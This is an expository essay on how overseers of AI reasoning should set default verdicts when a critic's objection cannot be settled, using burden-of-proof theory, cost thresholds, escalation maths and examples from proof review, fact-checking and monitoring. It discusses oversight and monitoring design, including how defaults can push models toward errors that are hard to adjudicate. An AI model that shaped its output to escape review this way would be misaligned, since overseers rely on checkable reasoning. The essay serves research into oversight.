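# Choosing a default verdict when an objection to an AI's reasoning cannot be settled

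## What an unresolved objection is and what a default verdict decides

A default verdict is the ruling on an AI system's answer when someone has objected to the reasoning behind it and nobody can establish whether the objection is right. The problem arises wherever people or other AI systems review reasoning they could not easily have produced themselves. The clearest cases are in mathematics, because a proof consists of steps and a reviewer can object to a specific one.

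An AI system writes a proof about a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group (Lie groups describe continuous symmetries, such as the rotations of space). One of its lemmas works only if the subgroup is linear, which roughly means that its elements can be written as matrices. A critic objects that the lemma does not follow, because the problem never mentions linearity and the subgroup need not be linear under the general definition. The person who has to rule on the proof knows that definition but not the field's conventions, and so cannot tell whether the gap is real. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) reports a very similar case, in which a single AI agent both raised the objection and had to rule on it. The proof was valid because specialists treat such groups as linear by convention, but the agent did not know this and rejected the proof.

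### The ruling on the objection and the verdict on the answer

Reviews of this kind involve three roles. The model is the AI system whose answer and reasoning are reviewed. The critic, an AI system or a person, raises objections. An objection is a claim that a stated part of the reasoning is wrong, unsupported or impossible to check. The overseer, who may be a person, an AI judge or a fixed procedure, rules on the objections and the answer.

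Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, rank AI models by having them write questions for each other and attack each other's answers. When one model claims to have found an error in another's answer, a verifier examines the objection within a fixed budget and returns "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". To do this, it examines a witness, a specific piece of evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test, which an overseer can check against a short excerpt of the answer.

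*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) contains an example of an upheld objection. The theorem states that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and the faulty proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². A critic can show the error by setting x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1 but the factorisation equals −1. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) contains an example of a rejected objection. An AI judge compared AI proofs of two propositions about square numbers with a longer human proof, and objected that the AI proofs left out the case of cubes. Two reviewers with mathematical training saw that the propositions did not ask about cubes.

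The verdict on an answer is separate from the verdict on an objection to it. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 expert referees to grade AI solutions to ten research problems. A rating of "minor revisions" counted as a pass, and it covered solutions with a few errors that the writer could readily correct. A referee could therefore uphold an objection and still accept the answer. Referees who hesitated over an error or gap were told to consider whether they were so sure a competent mathematician could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. If not, the solution needed major revisions and did not pass. Rejecting one objection also does not establish that an answer is correct, since the error may lie in a step that nobody has challenged.

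Sun's procedure separates the status of a step from the verdict on the proof. The agent divides a proof into steps and marks each one "open". A step becomes "verified" when the agent has written out a fuller derivation and supported every outside result it uses. It becomes "flawed" only when the agent can produce an explicit witness of error, and a second look returns it to "open" if the supposed flaw turns out to be a quibble or an unstated convention. Failure to close a difficult step does not count as a flaw. But the procedure rejects the whole proof after five consecutive resumptions without progress, so a proof can be rejected while one of its steps is still open.

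### Why objections stay unresolved

Objections stay unresolved for several reasons, which differ in who would have to do more work.

Sometimes an objection is unresolved because the overseer ran out of time. Suppose a critic claims that one case in a 400-case argument fails, and the overseer has checked only 250 cases by the deadline. More hours from the same overseer would settle this objection, which is true of few other unresolved objections.

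Lack of skill is a different problem from lack of time. In the Lie group case, more time with the same text would not have revealed the convention, but a specialist would have known it at once. Even experts cannot settle every claim. *RMA* (2026), a study of AI agents for research mathematics, allowed expert graders to mark a proof "inconclusive" when they could not establish a specialised claim with reasonable confidence.

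The reasoning may be too unclear to check. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI solutions tended to explain the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". An overseer asked whether such a step fails has very little to examine. Unclear reasoning can still be correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a 166-page AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the proof was correct, though one of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, called the paper "not written for humans". The model can do most of the useful work here by writing out the missing steps. Marro and colleagues also let a critic object to the unclarity itself with an "obscurity claim", which names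 the undefined symbol or unjustified assertion that prevents checking within the budget. An overseer can uphold that claim without knowing whether the answer is right.

A critique may also be too vague. "The limiting argument looks suspicious" identifies no step and gives no reason, so an overseer who tries to settle it must first invent the objection, which is the critic's job.

In the remaining cases, the question has no settled answer. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed eligible for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. That dispute is about what the prize question means, so checking lemmas will not end it, and somebody with authority over the question has to decide. The protocol of Marro and colleagues handles defective questions through an "ill-posedness claim". If the overseer upholds the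 claim, the question is dropped from the comparison and counts against neither side.

These causes are hard to tell apart. In the Lie group case, a specialist would blame the overseer's ignorance, but a newcomer could fairly reply that the text omitted an assumption. Sun takes a position between the two, attributing most of the remaining wrong rejections to unstated conventions and treating these as ambiguities in the expert benchmark. The diagnosis matters because an overseer who mistakes a lack of skill for a lack of time will spend extra hours on the objection without settling it.

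### Denying the conclusion and removing its support

Someone who objects to an argument may claim that its conclusion is false, or only that the reasons given do not establish it. In argumentation theory, the study of how arguments support and defeat one another, the first kind of objection is called a rebutting attack and the second an undercutting attack. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) illustrates undercutting with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. If an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on the object undercuts this reason, but gives no reason to think the object is some other colour.

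The objection to the factorisation above has the same effect. It invalidates the proof, but the theorem is still true because the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. The objection does not fit the theory exactly, because Prakken and Sartor (2009), in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, confine undercutting to arguments that make their conclusion merely plausible. In a valid deduction, nobody can break the link between true premises and the conclusion. A critic who says that a lemma does not follow is denying that the deduction was valid. Both kinds of objection remove the support for a conclusion without settling whether it is true.

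The Navier–Stokes proof has drawn a real objection of this type. Alongside the written paper, OpenAI published a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two versions differ. For one estimate in Lemma 8.6, the written proof controls the result with four additional derivatives of the input function, whereas the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves something weaker. They conclude that the computer check does not guarantee that the written argument is correct. They do not claim that the written argument is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Their objection therefore concerns whether the written proof is correct, not whether the theorem is true.

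An overseer has to decide what counts as the answer before ruling on it. If the task was to prove a theorem, the answer is the proof, and an upheld objection to an essential step makes the proof fail unless the step is easy to repair. If the task was to find a number, the same objection leaves the number unsupported, but it may still be correct.

### Who loses when the overseer remains undecided

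Courts have long had to decide cases that the evidence doesn't settle, and lawyers distinguish two meanings of "burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough material for a point to be considered at all. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the decision-maker is still undecided at the end. In *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, Prakken and Sartor (2018) reduce the burden of persuasion to the question of who loses in the end if the evidence is balanced.

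The two burdens can fall on different parties. In Prakken and Sartor's example of a murder trial, the defence must produce some evidence of self-defence before the court will consider it. The prosecution must then persuade the court that there was no self-defence, and a reasonable doubt leads to acquittal. In their contract example, both burdens fall on the defendant, who claims that she was insane when she accepted an offer. If the evidence on her insanity is balanced, the contract stands.

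Each pattern corresponds to a default verdict for AI reasoning. Under the murder pattern, the critic must supply a specific objection with some support. The model then has the burden of persuasion, so the answer fails if the overseer cannot decide. Under the contract pattern, the critic also has the burden of persuasion, so an unresolved objection leaves the answer in place. Prakken and Sartor also describe a tactical burden, which falls on whichever party would probably lose if the proceedings stopped then. It can shift back and forth as the model and the critic reply to each other, while the burden of persuasion stays where the rules assign it.

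What a critic must do to oblige the model to reply is less clear. Gordon and colleagues describe one theory in which asking a critical question is enough to shift the burden back to whoever made the argument, and another in which the questioner must first back the question with evidence. Carneades, their formal model of argument, allows both by sorting premises into three types. An ordinary premise always needs support, an assumption stands until somebody questions it, and an exception counts only when somebody produces evidence for it. In the Lie group dispute, if linearity is an assumption, the model must justify it once the critic questions it, but if non-linearity is an exception, the critic must give some reason to think that this particular subgroup is not linear.

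Carneades then assigns the burden of persuasion through a proof standard, which sets how strong the case for a statement must be. The weakest standard Gordon and colleagues define, "scintilla of evidence", requires at least one defensible argument for the statement, even if there are defensible arguments against it. The strictest, "dialectical validity", also requires that no argument against the statement be defensible. After the same exchange between model and critic, a statement can therefore meet the weakest standard but not the strictest.

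*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) acknowledges that people dispute how far legal burdens apply to argument outside the courts. Legal burdens help state a default precisely, but a court's reasons for placing a burden on one side, such as protecting the accused, may not apply to a proof or a piece of code.

### Why "not refuted" does not mean "true"

The argument from ignorance infers that a claim is true because nobody has refuted it, or false because nobody has proved it. Using a default verdict can easily lead to either mistake. Prakken and Sartor guard against both by distinguishing three statuses for a claim. A rational adjudicator is convinced that a "justified" claim is true and that an "overruled" claim is false, but is not convinced either way about a "defensible" claim. When a party fails to meet a burden of persuasion, the adjudicator has not been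 persuaded that the statement is true, but need not believe that it is false. A default tells the overseer what to do with a defensible answer and adds nothing to the evidence for it. Marro and colleagues, who base their notion of correctness on surviving criticism, concede that if no critic produces a witness, one knows only that the answer survived scrutiny.

Failure to find an error in an argument can still be evidence that the argument is sound. Walton's *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation* has a section on the "nonfallaciousness" of the argument from ignorance. The inference has force when a search would probably have found any error that existed. If specialists try for a week to refute a lemma and find no error, that supports the lemma to some degree, but it gains almost no support from a critic who skimmed it and raised no objection.

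### Defaults that nobody wrote down

A review procedure that has no rule for undecided cases still has a default, because the answer is either used or not used. Suppose a software team's review form has no option for "cannot tell". The team has accepted a disputed change if the release includes it, and has rejected the change if it stays in a queue until everyone forgets it.

Grading scales can have the same effect. For an earlier set of problems, the graders in *RMA* could choose "inconclusive" for a proof with a gap that might be repairable. For the second set, they could choose only "pass", for solutions that were flawless or needed minor revisions, or "fail". A grader who cannot tell whether a gap is minor has no good reason to pass the proof, so doubt will tend to count against it. Marro and colleagues state that they drop unresolved disputes from the ranking, so a model whose errors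 are especially hard to adjudicate is not penalized for them.

Accepting an answer by default risks letting a wrong one through (over-acceptance, or a false positive), while rejecting by default risks losing a right one (over-rejection, or a false negative). Withholding a verdict avoids both errors for the moment but leaves whoever needed the answer without it. How much doubt should block an answer depends on how much harm each error does, and many evaluations measure only one of the two. In *QED* (2026), a test of a system that writes proofs for open problems, an AI verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. The verifier did well on over-acceptance, but this doesn't show how many of the other 197 proofs were correct, and a verifier that rejected all 214 would also have had no false positives. Sun reports both errors on 21 proofs. The step-by-step procedure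 accepted none of the ten invalid proofs and failed to verify three of the eleven valid ones.

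## Work out how much doubt should block a conclusion

An overseer who cannot settle an objection can still estimate how likely the answer is to be right. No single probability threshold suits every decision, as *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) illustrates with two medical examples. A vaccine can be worthwhile for someone with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the disease, because the vaccine costs little and the disease does great harm. A dangerous experimental treatment can be a bad choice even for a patient with a 90% chance of dying without it, if it would rarely help and might kill someone who would have recovered. The same reasoning gives a rule for AI answers once someone has estimated the harm from accepting a wrong answer and the harm from rejecting a right one.

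### Choosing between accepting and rejecting

Let p be the probability that the answer is right, given everything the overseer knows, including that an objection is unresolved. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, p could be close to 1 for the computer-checked theorem and lower for the written proof.

Let A be the loss from over-acceptance and R the loss from over-rejection, each measured by how much worse the wrong verdict is than the right one. If rejecting a correct proof would add three days to a team's work and accepting it would save them two, R is five days.

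An overseer who accepts the answer is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p)A. An overseer who rejects it is mistaken with probability p, so the expected cost of rejecting is pR. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)A < pR. Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + R), so the overseer should accept when

p > A/(A + R).

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the answer passes when it is more likely right than wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the answer passes only when p, the probability that it is right, is above 10/11, or about 91%. A doubt of just over 9% is then enough to block it.

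The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so it is the same for A = 10 and R = 1 as for A = 1,000 and R = 100. Kaplow uses this point against a common argument that the high stakes of a criminal trial justify its standard of proof. High stakes make it worse to acquit a guilty person as well as to convict an innocent one, and the threshold does not change if both costs rise by the same factor. Someone who wants a stricter threshold because a problem is important therefore has to show that importance raises A by a larger factor than R.

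The rule can also be written in odds, as p/(1 − p) > A/R. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) derives this form for a system that checks scientific claims. The system splits a claim into conditions, marks some as critical, and compares each condition with the available evidence. It supports the claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition. This requirement does not ensure that the odds exceed A/R, although Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose the odds start at 1, and two critical conditions each find support twice as often when the claim is true as when it is false. Support for both conditions raises the odds to 4, well below the 10 required when A = 10 and R = 1.

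Applying the threshold to each step of an argument would also be a mistake. If ten steps each independently have a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%. Each step would need about a 99% chance of being sound for the whole argument to reach 91%.

### Paying for a better reviewer

Now suppose that the overseer can pass the case to a better reviewer at a cost of E, and that this reviewer always gives the correct verdict. Escalation then costs E whatever the truth is. The overseer should compare this with the expected cost of ruling at once:

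- Accepting costs no more than escalating when (1 − p)A ≤ E, which means p ≥ 1 − E/A.
- Rejecting costs no more than escalating when pR ≤ E, which means p ≤ E/R.
- Between these two values, escalating is cheapest.

The middle band exists only if E/R is less than 1 − E/A, which simplifies to E < AR/(A + R). That limit is the expected loss from ruling at once when p equals the threshold A/(A + R), where accepting and rejecting are equally bad. If E, the loss from escalating to a better reviewer, is above that limit, escalation is never worthwhile and the overseer should go back to the simple threshold.

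The idea comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1957), who studied machines that read printed characters, put weights on errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best recognition system. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits his 1970 paper with the cost-based model of the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to classify an uncertain case. In that field, "rejecting" a case means giving no verdict on it, so it corresponds to abstention or escalation here, not to a ruling against the answer. In the simplest version of Chow's rule, every error has a penalty of 1 and declining has a penalty of t, and the classifier names a class only if that class's probability is at least 1 − t. Setting A = R = 1 and E = t in the conditions above gives the same rule.

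Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that abstaining carries no penalty (E = 0). The middle band then stretches from 0 to 1, so the overseer should abstain on every answer that is not certain to be right or wrong. They avoid this result by controlling coverage, the share of cases on which the system gives a verdict. An overseer without a coverage target needs a realistic figure for E, which includes the harm of leaving people to wait.

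### What an unresolved objection is worth as evidence

The rule needs a value for p, and the unresolved objection is part of the evidence for it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (rate of unresolved objections against right answers ÷ rate against wrong answers).

The prior odds are the odds that the answer is right before the overseer takes the objection into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If unresolved objections are equally common against right and wrong answers, the fraction is 1 and the objection doesn't change the odds, however worrying it sounds. This could happen if a critic objects to every long proof, right or wrong.

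Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Objections stay unresolved against 15% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, which is 120 right answers and 60 wrong ones. So 120 of the 180 answers with an unresolved objection are right, and p is about 0.67. The formula gives the same result, since multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 1 by 15/30 gives posterior odds of 2 to 1.

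The objection is real evidence against the answer, since it lowered the probability that the answer is right from 0.8 to 0.67. The answer is still twice as likely to be right as wrong, so whether to accept it depends on the loss from accepting a wrong answer (A) and the loss from rejecting a right one (R). With A = R = 1, accepting all 180 answers gives a total loss of 60 and rejecting them all gives 120, so the overseer should accept. With A = 10 and R = 1, accepting them gives 600 and rejecting them still gives 120, so the overseer should reject them if escalation isn't available, even though two thirds are right. If the overseer can escalate at a loss of E = 0.5 per answer, escalating all 180 gives 90 and is the best choice when A = 10.

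An unresolved objection can raise the probability that an answer is right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the overseer is good at confirming real errors. Of the wrong answers, the overseer upholds objections to 160, leaves objections to 20 unresolved, and receives none to the other 20. Of the 800 right answers, the overseer wrongly upholds objections to 40, leaves objections to 160 unresolved, and receives none to the other 600. Then 160 of the 180 answers with an unresolved objection are right, or 89%, compared with 80% of all answers. The share is higher because the overseer has already caught most of the wrong answers. Answers with an unresolved objection are still less reliable than those that drew no objection, of which 97% are right.

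Several unresolved objections to an answer should lower confidence in it more than one objection would only if they are separate evidence. If two objections each halve the odds independently, the odds in the main example fall from 4 to 1, and p falls to 0.5. If the second objection restates the first, p falls only to 0.67. Abdaljalil and colleagues describe the same risk of double counting in their system, where one sentence of evidence may bear on several conditions.

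### How easily the verdict changes

The table keeps the 800 right and 200 wrong answers and changes the rates of unresolved objections.

| Unresolved, right answers | Unresolved, wrong answers | Right and wrong in the unresolved group | p | A = R = 1 | A = 10, R = 1, no escalation | A = 10, R = 1, E = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 120 and 60 | 0.67 | accept | reject | escalate |
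| 15% | 15% | 120 and 30 | 0.80 | accept | reject | escalate |
| 15% | 75% | 120 and 150 | 0.44 | reject | reject | reject |
| 5% | 30% | 40 and 60 | 0.40 | reject | reject | reject |
| 20% | 10% | 160 and 20 | 0.89 | accept | reject | escalate |
| 30% | 5% | 240 and 10 | 0.96 | accept | accept | accept |

Some of these verdicts are quite stable. If the two errors are equally bad, the overseer should accept unless unresolved objections are at least four times as common against wrong answers as against right ones, because the prior odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. With A = 10 and no escalation, the overseer should reject unless unresolved objections are at least two and a half times as common against right answers as against wrong ones.

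When p is near the threshold, a small change in the rates can change the verdict. With A = 2 and R = 1, the threshold is 2/3, which is also the value of p in the original example. If the rate for right answers rises from 15% to 16%, p becomes 0.68 and the overseer should accept. If it falls to 14%, p becomes 0.65 and the overseer should reject. Few organisations will know their rates that accurately. Suppose the 30% figure came from a trial in which objections stayed unresolved against 6 of 20 wrong answers. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 54%, which puts p between 0.53 and 0.83. If A and R are equal, the overseer should accept throughout that range. With A = 2 and R = 1, the range includes the threshold, so the trial doesn't show which verdict is right.

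The share of right answers before any objection matters just as much. Kaplow shows this with evidence that appears in 10% of cases where the defendant did the harmful act and 5% of cases where the defendant did not. With 100 cases of each kind, the evidence appears in 10 harmful cases and 5 harmless ones, so a defendant with this evidence against them is probably liable. With only 20 harmful cases and 100 harmless ones, it appears in 2 harmful cases and 5 harmless ones, so the defendant is probably not liable. The share of right answers can fall in the same way when an overseer moves from easy problems to hard ones. If only 300 of 1,000 answers are right and the objection rates stay at 15% and 30%, the unresolved group contains 45 right answers and 210 wrong ones, and p falls to 0.18.

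Many systems estimate p from a confidence score, which adds another source of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and undecided cases when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data and reports better results with them on remote-sensing images.

If a confidence score is any good, dropping the least confident verdicts should lower the error rate among the rest. Abdaljalil and colleagues found that this held on one dataset and failed on another. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence chosen by people, dropping the least confident fifth of verdicts lowered the error rates of all six language models from about 60% to about 50%. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the error rates of all six models were higher after the same cut. For gpt-4o-mini,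 the rate rose from 51.5% to 56%. An overseer who used that score as p on these biomedical questions would hold back verdicts that were right more often than the ones let through, and no choice of A, R and E would correct this.

### When the better reviewer can also fail

The calculation for escalation assumed that the second reviewer always settles the case correctly. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* that a fixed penalty for declining to decide is the special case where the next decision-maker's expected loss is constant. If the next reviewer makes more mistakes on some cases, escalating those cases has a higher expected loss.

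Suppose the reviewer wrongly accepts a share a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share r of right ones. The expected cost of escalation becomes

E + (1 − p)aA + prR.

In the example with A = 10, R = 1 and E = 0.5, escalating the 180 unresolved answers to a perfect reviewer gave a loss of 90. A reviewer who is wrong about 5% of the answers of each kind rejects 6 of the 120 right answers and accepts 3 of the 60 wrong ones. These mistakes add 6 and 30, bringing the loss to 126. Rejecting all 180 answers gives a loss of 120, so escalation is no longer worthwhile. At an error rate of 4%, escalating is still slightly better than rejecting. The band of probabilities in which the overseer should escalate also shrinks, from 0.50–0.95 with a perfect reviewer to about 0.69–0.94 with one who errs 5% of the time.

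The reviewer may also return a case undecided. If the overseer then rejects the answer, escalating is better than rejecting at the outset only when the reviewer settles a large enough share of cases. In the example, the break-even share is three quarters. Escalating all 180 answers incurs a loss of 90. If the reviewer settles three quarters of them correctly and leaves 45 undecided, about 30 of those 45 will be right, so rejecting all 45 brings the total loss to about 120, the same as rejecting all 180 answers without escalating.

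Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment suggests that these limits matter in practice. They gave several fact-checking procedures the same evidence on 300 real-world claims. In one procedure, the "Tribunal", two AI roles propose quoted findings, a third checks what each quotation establishes, and a program derives a verdict or abstains. The Tribunal abstained on almost half the claims, and 77% to 81% of its verdicts were correct. Using its verdicts, where it gave them, in place of a single AI judge's raised accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points, but also overturned 4% to 5% of the judge's correct verdicts. The Tribunal was therefore useful as a second stage, but far from the perfect reviewer in the simple formula.

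A larger model was not a better reviewer either. The judge with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was right on 156 claims, while a judge from the same family with 9 billion was right on 186. The larger judge declined to decide much more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. The experiment used ordinary factual claims, not disputed reasoning, so its error rates may not carry over. It is still a good reason to test a second reviewer before relying on it.

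### What legal standards of proof imply about costs

Courts also use thresholds, usually stated in words. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not (the "preponderance of the evidence"). Some civil matters require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". Kaplow cites a survey in which federal judges put "clear and convincing" at 75% on average and "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90%. Rearranging the threshold formula shows what each figure would imply if a court chose it to minimise the harm from mistakes.

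| Standard | Approximate probability | Implied ratio of A to R |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | just over 50% | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 3 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 9 |

Here A is the harm from wrongly finding for the side with the burden of persuasion, and R is the harm from wrongly finding against it. An organisation that accepts AI proofs only "beyond a reasonable doubt" treats accepting a flawed proof as roughly nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one.

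These figures are rough. About a third of the judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90%, and most of the others chose 80%, 85%, 95% or 100%. The implied ratio is 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, and no finite ratio would justify 100%. Most American courts discourage trial judges from putting a number on the standard, or forbid it. The usual argument for the civil standard fits the cost rule, because judges and textbooks often say that a mistake in favour of the plaintiff is no worse than one in favour of the defendant. Kaplow finds this argument weak and suspects that 50% appeals largely because it is an obvious number to settle on.

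Cheng (2013) argues in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* that the civil standard of proof is a ratio of probabilities rather than an absolute threshold of 0.5. The two readings give the same verdict when an overseer compares "right" with "wrong", since a probability above 0.5 is the same as odds above 1. Their verdicts can differ when the critic offers a rival answer. Suppose the model answers 7, the critic answers 9, and the overseer thinks 7 has a 40% chance of being right and 9 has a 20% chance. The ratio favours the model by 2 to 1, but 7 is still more likely wrong than right. If wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, accepting 7 would be a mistake unless the overseer has to choose one of the two.

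### Thresholds that change what people submit

Kaplow's main argument goes further than the cost rule. It holds that a legal threshold should depend on how it changes behaviour, and that the probability that this particular defendant did something harmful is mostly irrelevant. If a court accepts slightly weaker evidence, the expected penalty rises for people who do harmful things and for people who do harmless things that look similar. This prevents some harmful acts, which Kaplow calls deterrence, and some harmless ones, which he calls chilling. The size of each effect depends on how many people were close to deciding against the act. At the best threshold, a further small change would gain as much from deterrence as it loses from chilling.

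A stricter standard can therefore produce more wrongful findings of liability. Suppose 100 harmless acts come before a court each year and it wrongly penalises 5% of them, or 5 acts. The court then demands stronger evidence, and its error rate falls to 3%. If people now feel free to do many more harmless things that look suspicious, and 300 such acts reach the court each year, it wrongly penalises 9. Kaplow claims only that nothing makes this outcome unlikely, not that it always happens.

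He makes an exception for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug or allow a merger. In these cases, he says, the decision-maker should weight the probabilities by the harms and benefits. For harmful and harmless applicants separately, his formula multiplies the number of applicants, the chance that they would produce the evidence at hand, and the average gain or loss from refusing them. These three factors correspond to the prior odds, the rates of unresolved objections, and the losses A and R.

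Ruling on one finished answer is like licensing a drug. The model has already written the answer, and the overseer only has to decide whether anyone should use it, so the cost threshold applies directly. A standing default for thousands of answers is closer to Kaplow's main case, if someone can respond to it. If unresolved objections never block an answer, developers who favour models with high acceptance rates may end up with models whose errors are hard to pin down. Suppose this raised the rate of unresolved objections against wrong answers from 30% to 75%. In the 1,000-answer example, p would fall from 0.67 to 0.44, and accepting would no longer have the lower expected cost, even with equal costs for the two kinds of error.

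A default of rejection creates the opposite incentive, because a critic who gains from blocking answers has a reason to raise objections that nobody can settle. If objections stayed unresolved against 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the default would reject 480 right answers to stop 120 wrong ones. An unresolved objection would also give no information about whether an answer was right, because the two rates would be equal.

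How far this argument applies depends on who can adapt to the default. A model that has finished training and is not told about the default will not change its answers in response, but human critics can adjust within days, and developers can train the next model differently. Kaplow admits that the evidence needed to set such thresholds in law is not readily available. An organisation that reviews AI answers has one advantage, because it can measure the rates of unresolved objections again after a new default takes effect and recalculate p.

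## Set the default according to what depends on the conclusion

The threshold depends on two figures, the harm from accepting a wrong answer (A) and the harm from rejecting a right one (R). Both depend partly on what the answer is used for. A mathematician who mentions a theorem in a footnote loses little if it turns out to be false, but one who has spent two years working out its consequences may lose all of that work. The appropriate default for the same unresolved objection can therefore differ when people use the same answer for different purposes.

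### What each mistake costs in practice

Accepting a wrong answer can do harm directly. If an AI model concludes that a bridge can carry heavier lorries and an engineer wrongly accepts this, the bridge may collapse. In research the harm usually comes later, as other people build on the result. If five teams each spend three months on the consequences of a false lemma, they lose fifteen months of work between them, and the loss grows until somebody finds the error. Acceptance can also weaken later checks. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI code reviewer trained at OpenAI and calls over-reliance on it a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee that the code is safe.

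Rejecting a right answer loses whatever it would have made possible, such as a new treatment or a faster program. Reviewers may have to recheck the same argument when somebody resubmits it, and if the answer was a warning, people stay exposed to the danger. These losses are harder to see because nobody investigates a correct proof that a reviewer threw away, as they would a collapsed bridge. An organisation that estimates its losses from past incidents will therefore tend to set R too low.

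### Four questions about the decision

To estimate how much harm a wrong verdict would do, an overseer can ask whether anyone could undo the action, how much harm a delay would do, whether it is safe to leave things as they are, and whether a later check would catch a mistake.

Suppose an AI model concludes that a company can delete its old backups because newer copies contain the same files. A critic objects that one of the newer copies may be incomplete, and the only engineer who can check is away until Monday. The deletion can't be undone, so checking afterwards would be too late. Waiting means storing the backups for three more days, and the files are safe in the meantime. These are all reasons to keep the backups until the engineer can check.

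Now suppose the model concludes that the company's backups have been failing since March, and the critic objects that the model may have read an outdated log. Leaving things as they are may not be safe, since a disk failure over the weekend could destroy the only copy of the files. An extra backup takes a few hours and does no damage if the model was wrong. The company should act on the model's conclusion, even though this objection is no easier to settle than the first one.

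A reliable later check can change the default considerably. Suppose a wrong acceptance causes a loss of 10,000 and a wrong rejection a loss of 200, so the overseer should accept only if the answer is at least 98% likely to be right. If a test catches 95% of wrong acceptances before they do harm, and reversing each of those causes a loss of 100, the expected loss from a wrong acceptance falls to 595 and the threshold to about 75%. But if the testers relax because a reviewer has already accepted the answer, they will catch fewer than 95%.

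Developers already use reversibility to sort risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the AI capabilities that the company tracks most closely, and one is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Stopping an activity is often reversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access.

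### When rejecting the answer is the dangerous choice

Ruling against the model can be risky, though it seems cautious because people usually imagine the model proposing something new. If the model concludes that a system is unsafe, rejecting that conclusion leaves the system running, so an overseer who rejects too readily will ignore true warnings. Suppose acting on a false warning would interrupt the system for an hour, and ignoring a true one would do fifty times as much harm. The overseer should then act on any warning with more than about a 2% chance of being right, so an objection that lowers the chance from 40% to 20% shouldn't change the decision.

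OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of this kind. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default is therefore to pause, and anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alert is false.

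OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 also recommend that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

A default is clearer when it names an action. "Reject if unresolved" stops a training run when the model's answer is "this run is safe", but lets the run continue when the answer is "this run is unsafe". "Pause if unresolved" has the same effect however someone phrases the question.

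Even short pauses add up. If a monitor raises 20 false alerts a day and each one stops work for half an hour, ten hours of work are lost. The team may then start dismissing alerts without reading them, in which case the default no longer protects anyone. A rule of pausing on every unresolved alert therefore works only if false alerts are rare or staff can rule them out quickly.

### Code review, where a false alarm costs a developer's time

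The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues trained comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Each comment is an objection that a developer has to read and investigate. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise this quantity:

The expected value of a comment is the chance it is correct times the loss it would prevent, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance it is wrong times the harm a false alarm would do.

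Suppose a correct comment saves 120 minutes of later repair, checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does further damage equivalent to losing 5 minutes. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 12% chance of being correct. If it would save 2,000 minutes of repair, the threshold falls below 1%. A comment on a typo that saves 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes 10 minutes.

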